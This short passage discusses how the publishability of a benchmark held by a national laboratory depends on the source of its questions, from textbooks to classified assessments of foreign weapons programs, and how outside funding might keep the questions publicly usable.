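How much of a benchmark a national laboratory can publish depends on where the questions came from. Los Alamos published its proinsulin experiment, so a benchmark drawn from textbooks could well be published in part, unless officials classified it as a compilation. If the questions draw on secret assessments of foreign weapons programs, only people with clearances may see them, and the same probably applies to the graded answers. A team that wants universities to keep using its benchmark might therefore write the questions with foundation money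 and then lend the laboratory a copy. The laboratory could restrict its own results, but the original questions would probably stay outside the government's control.
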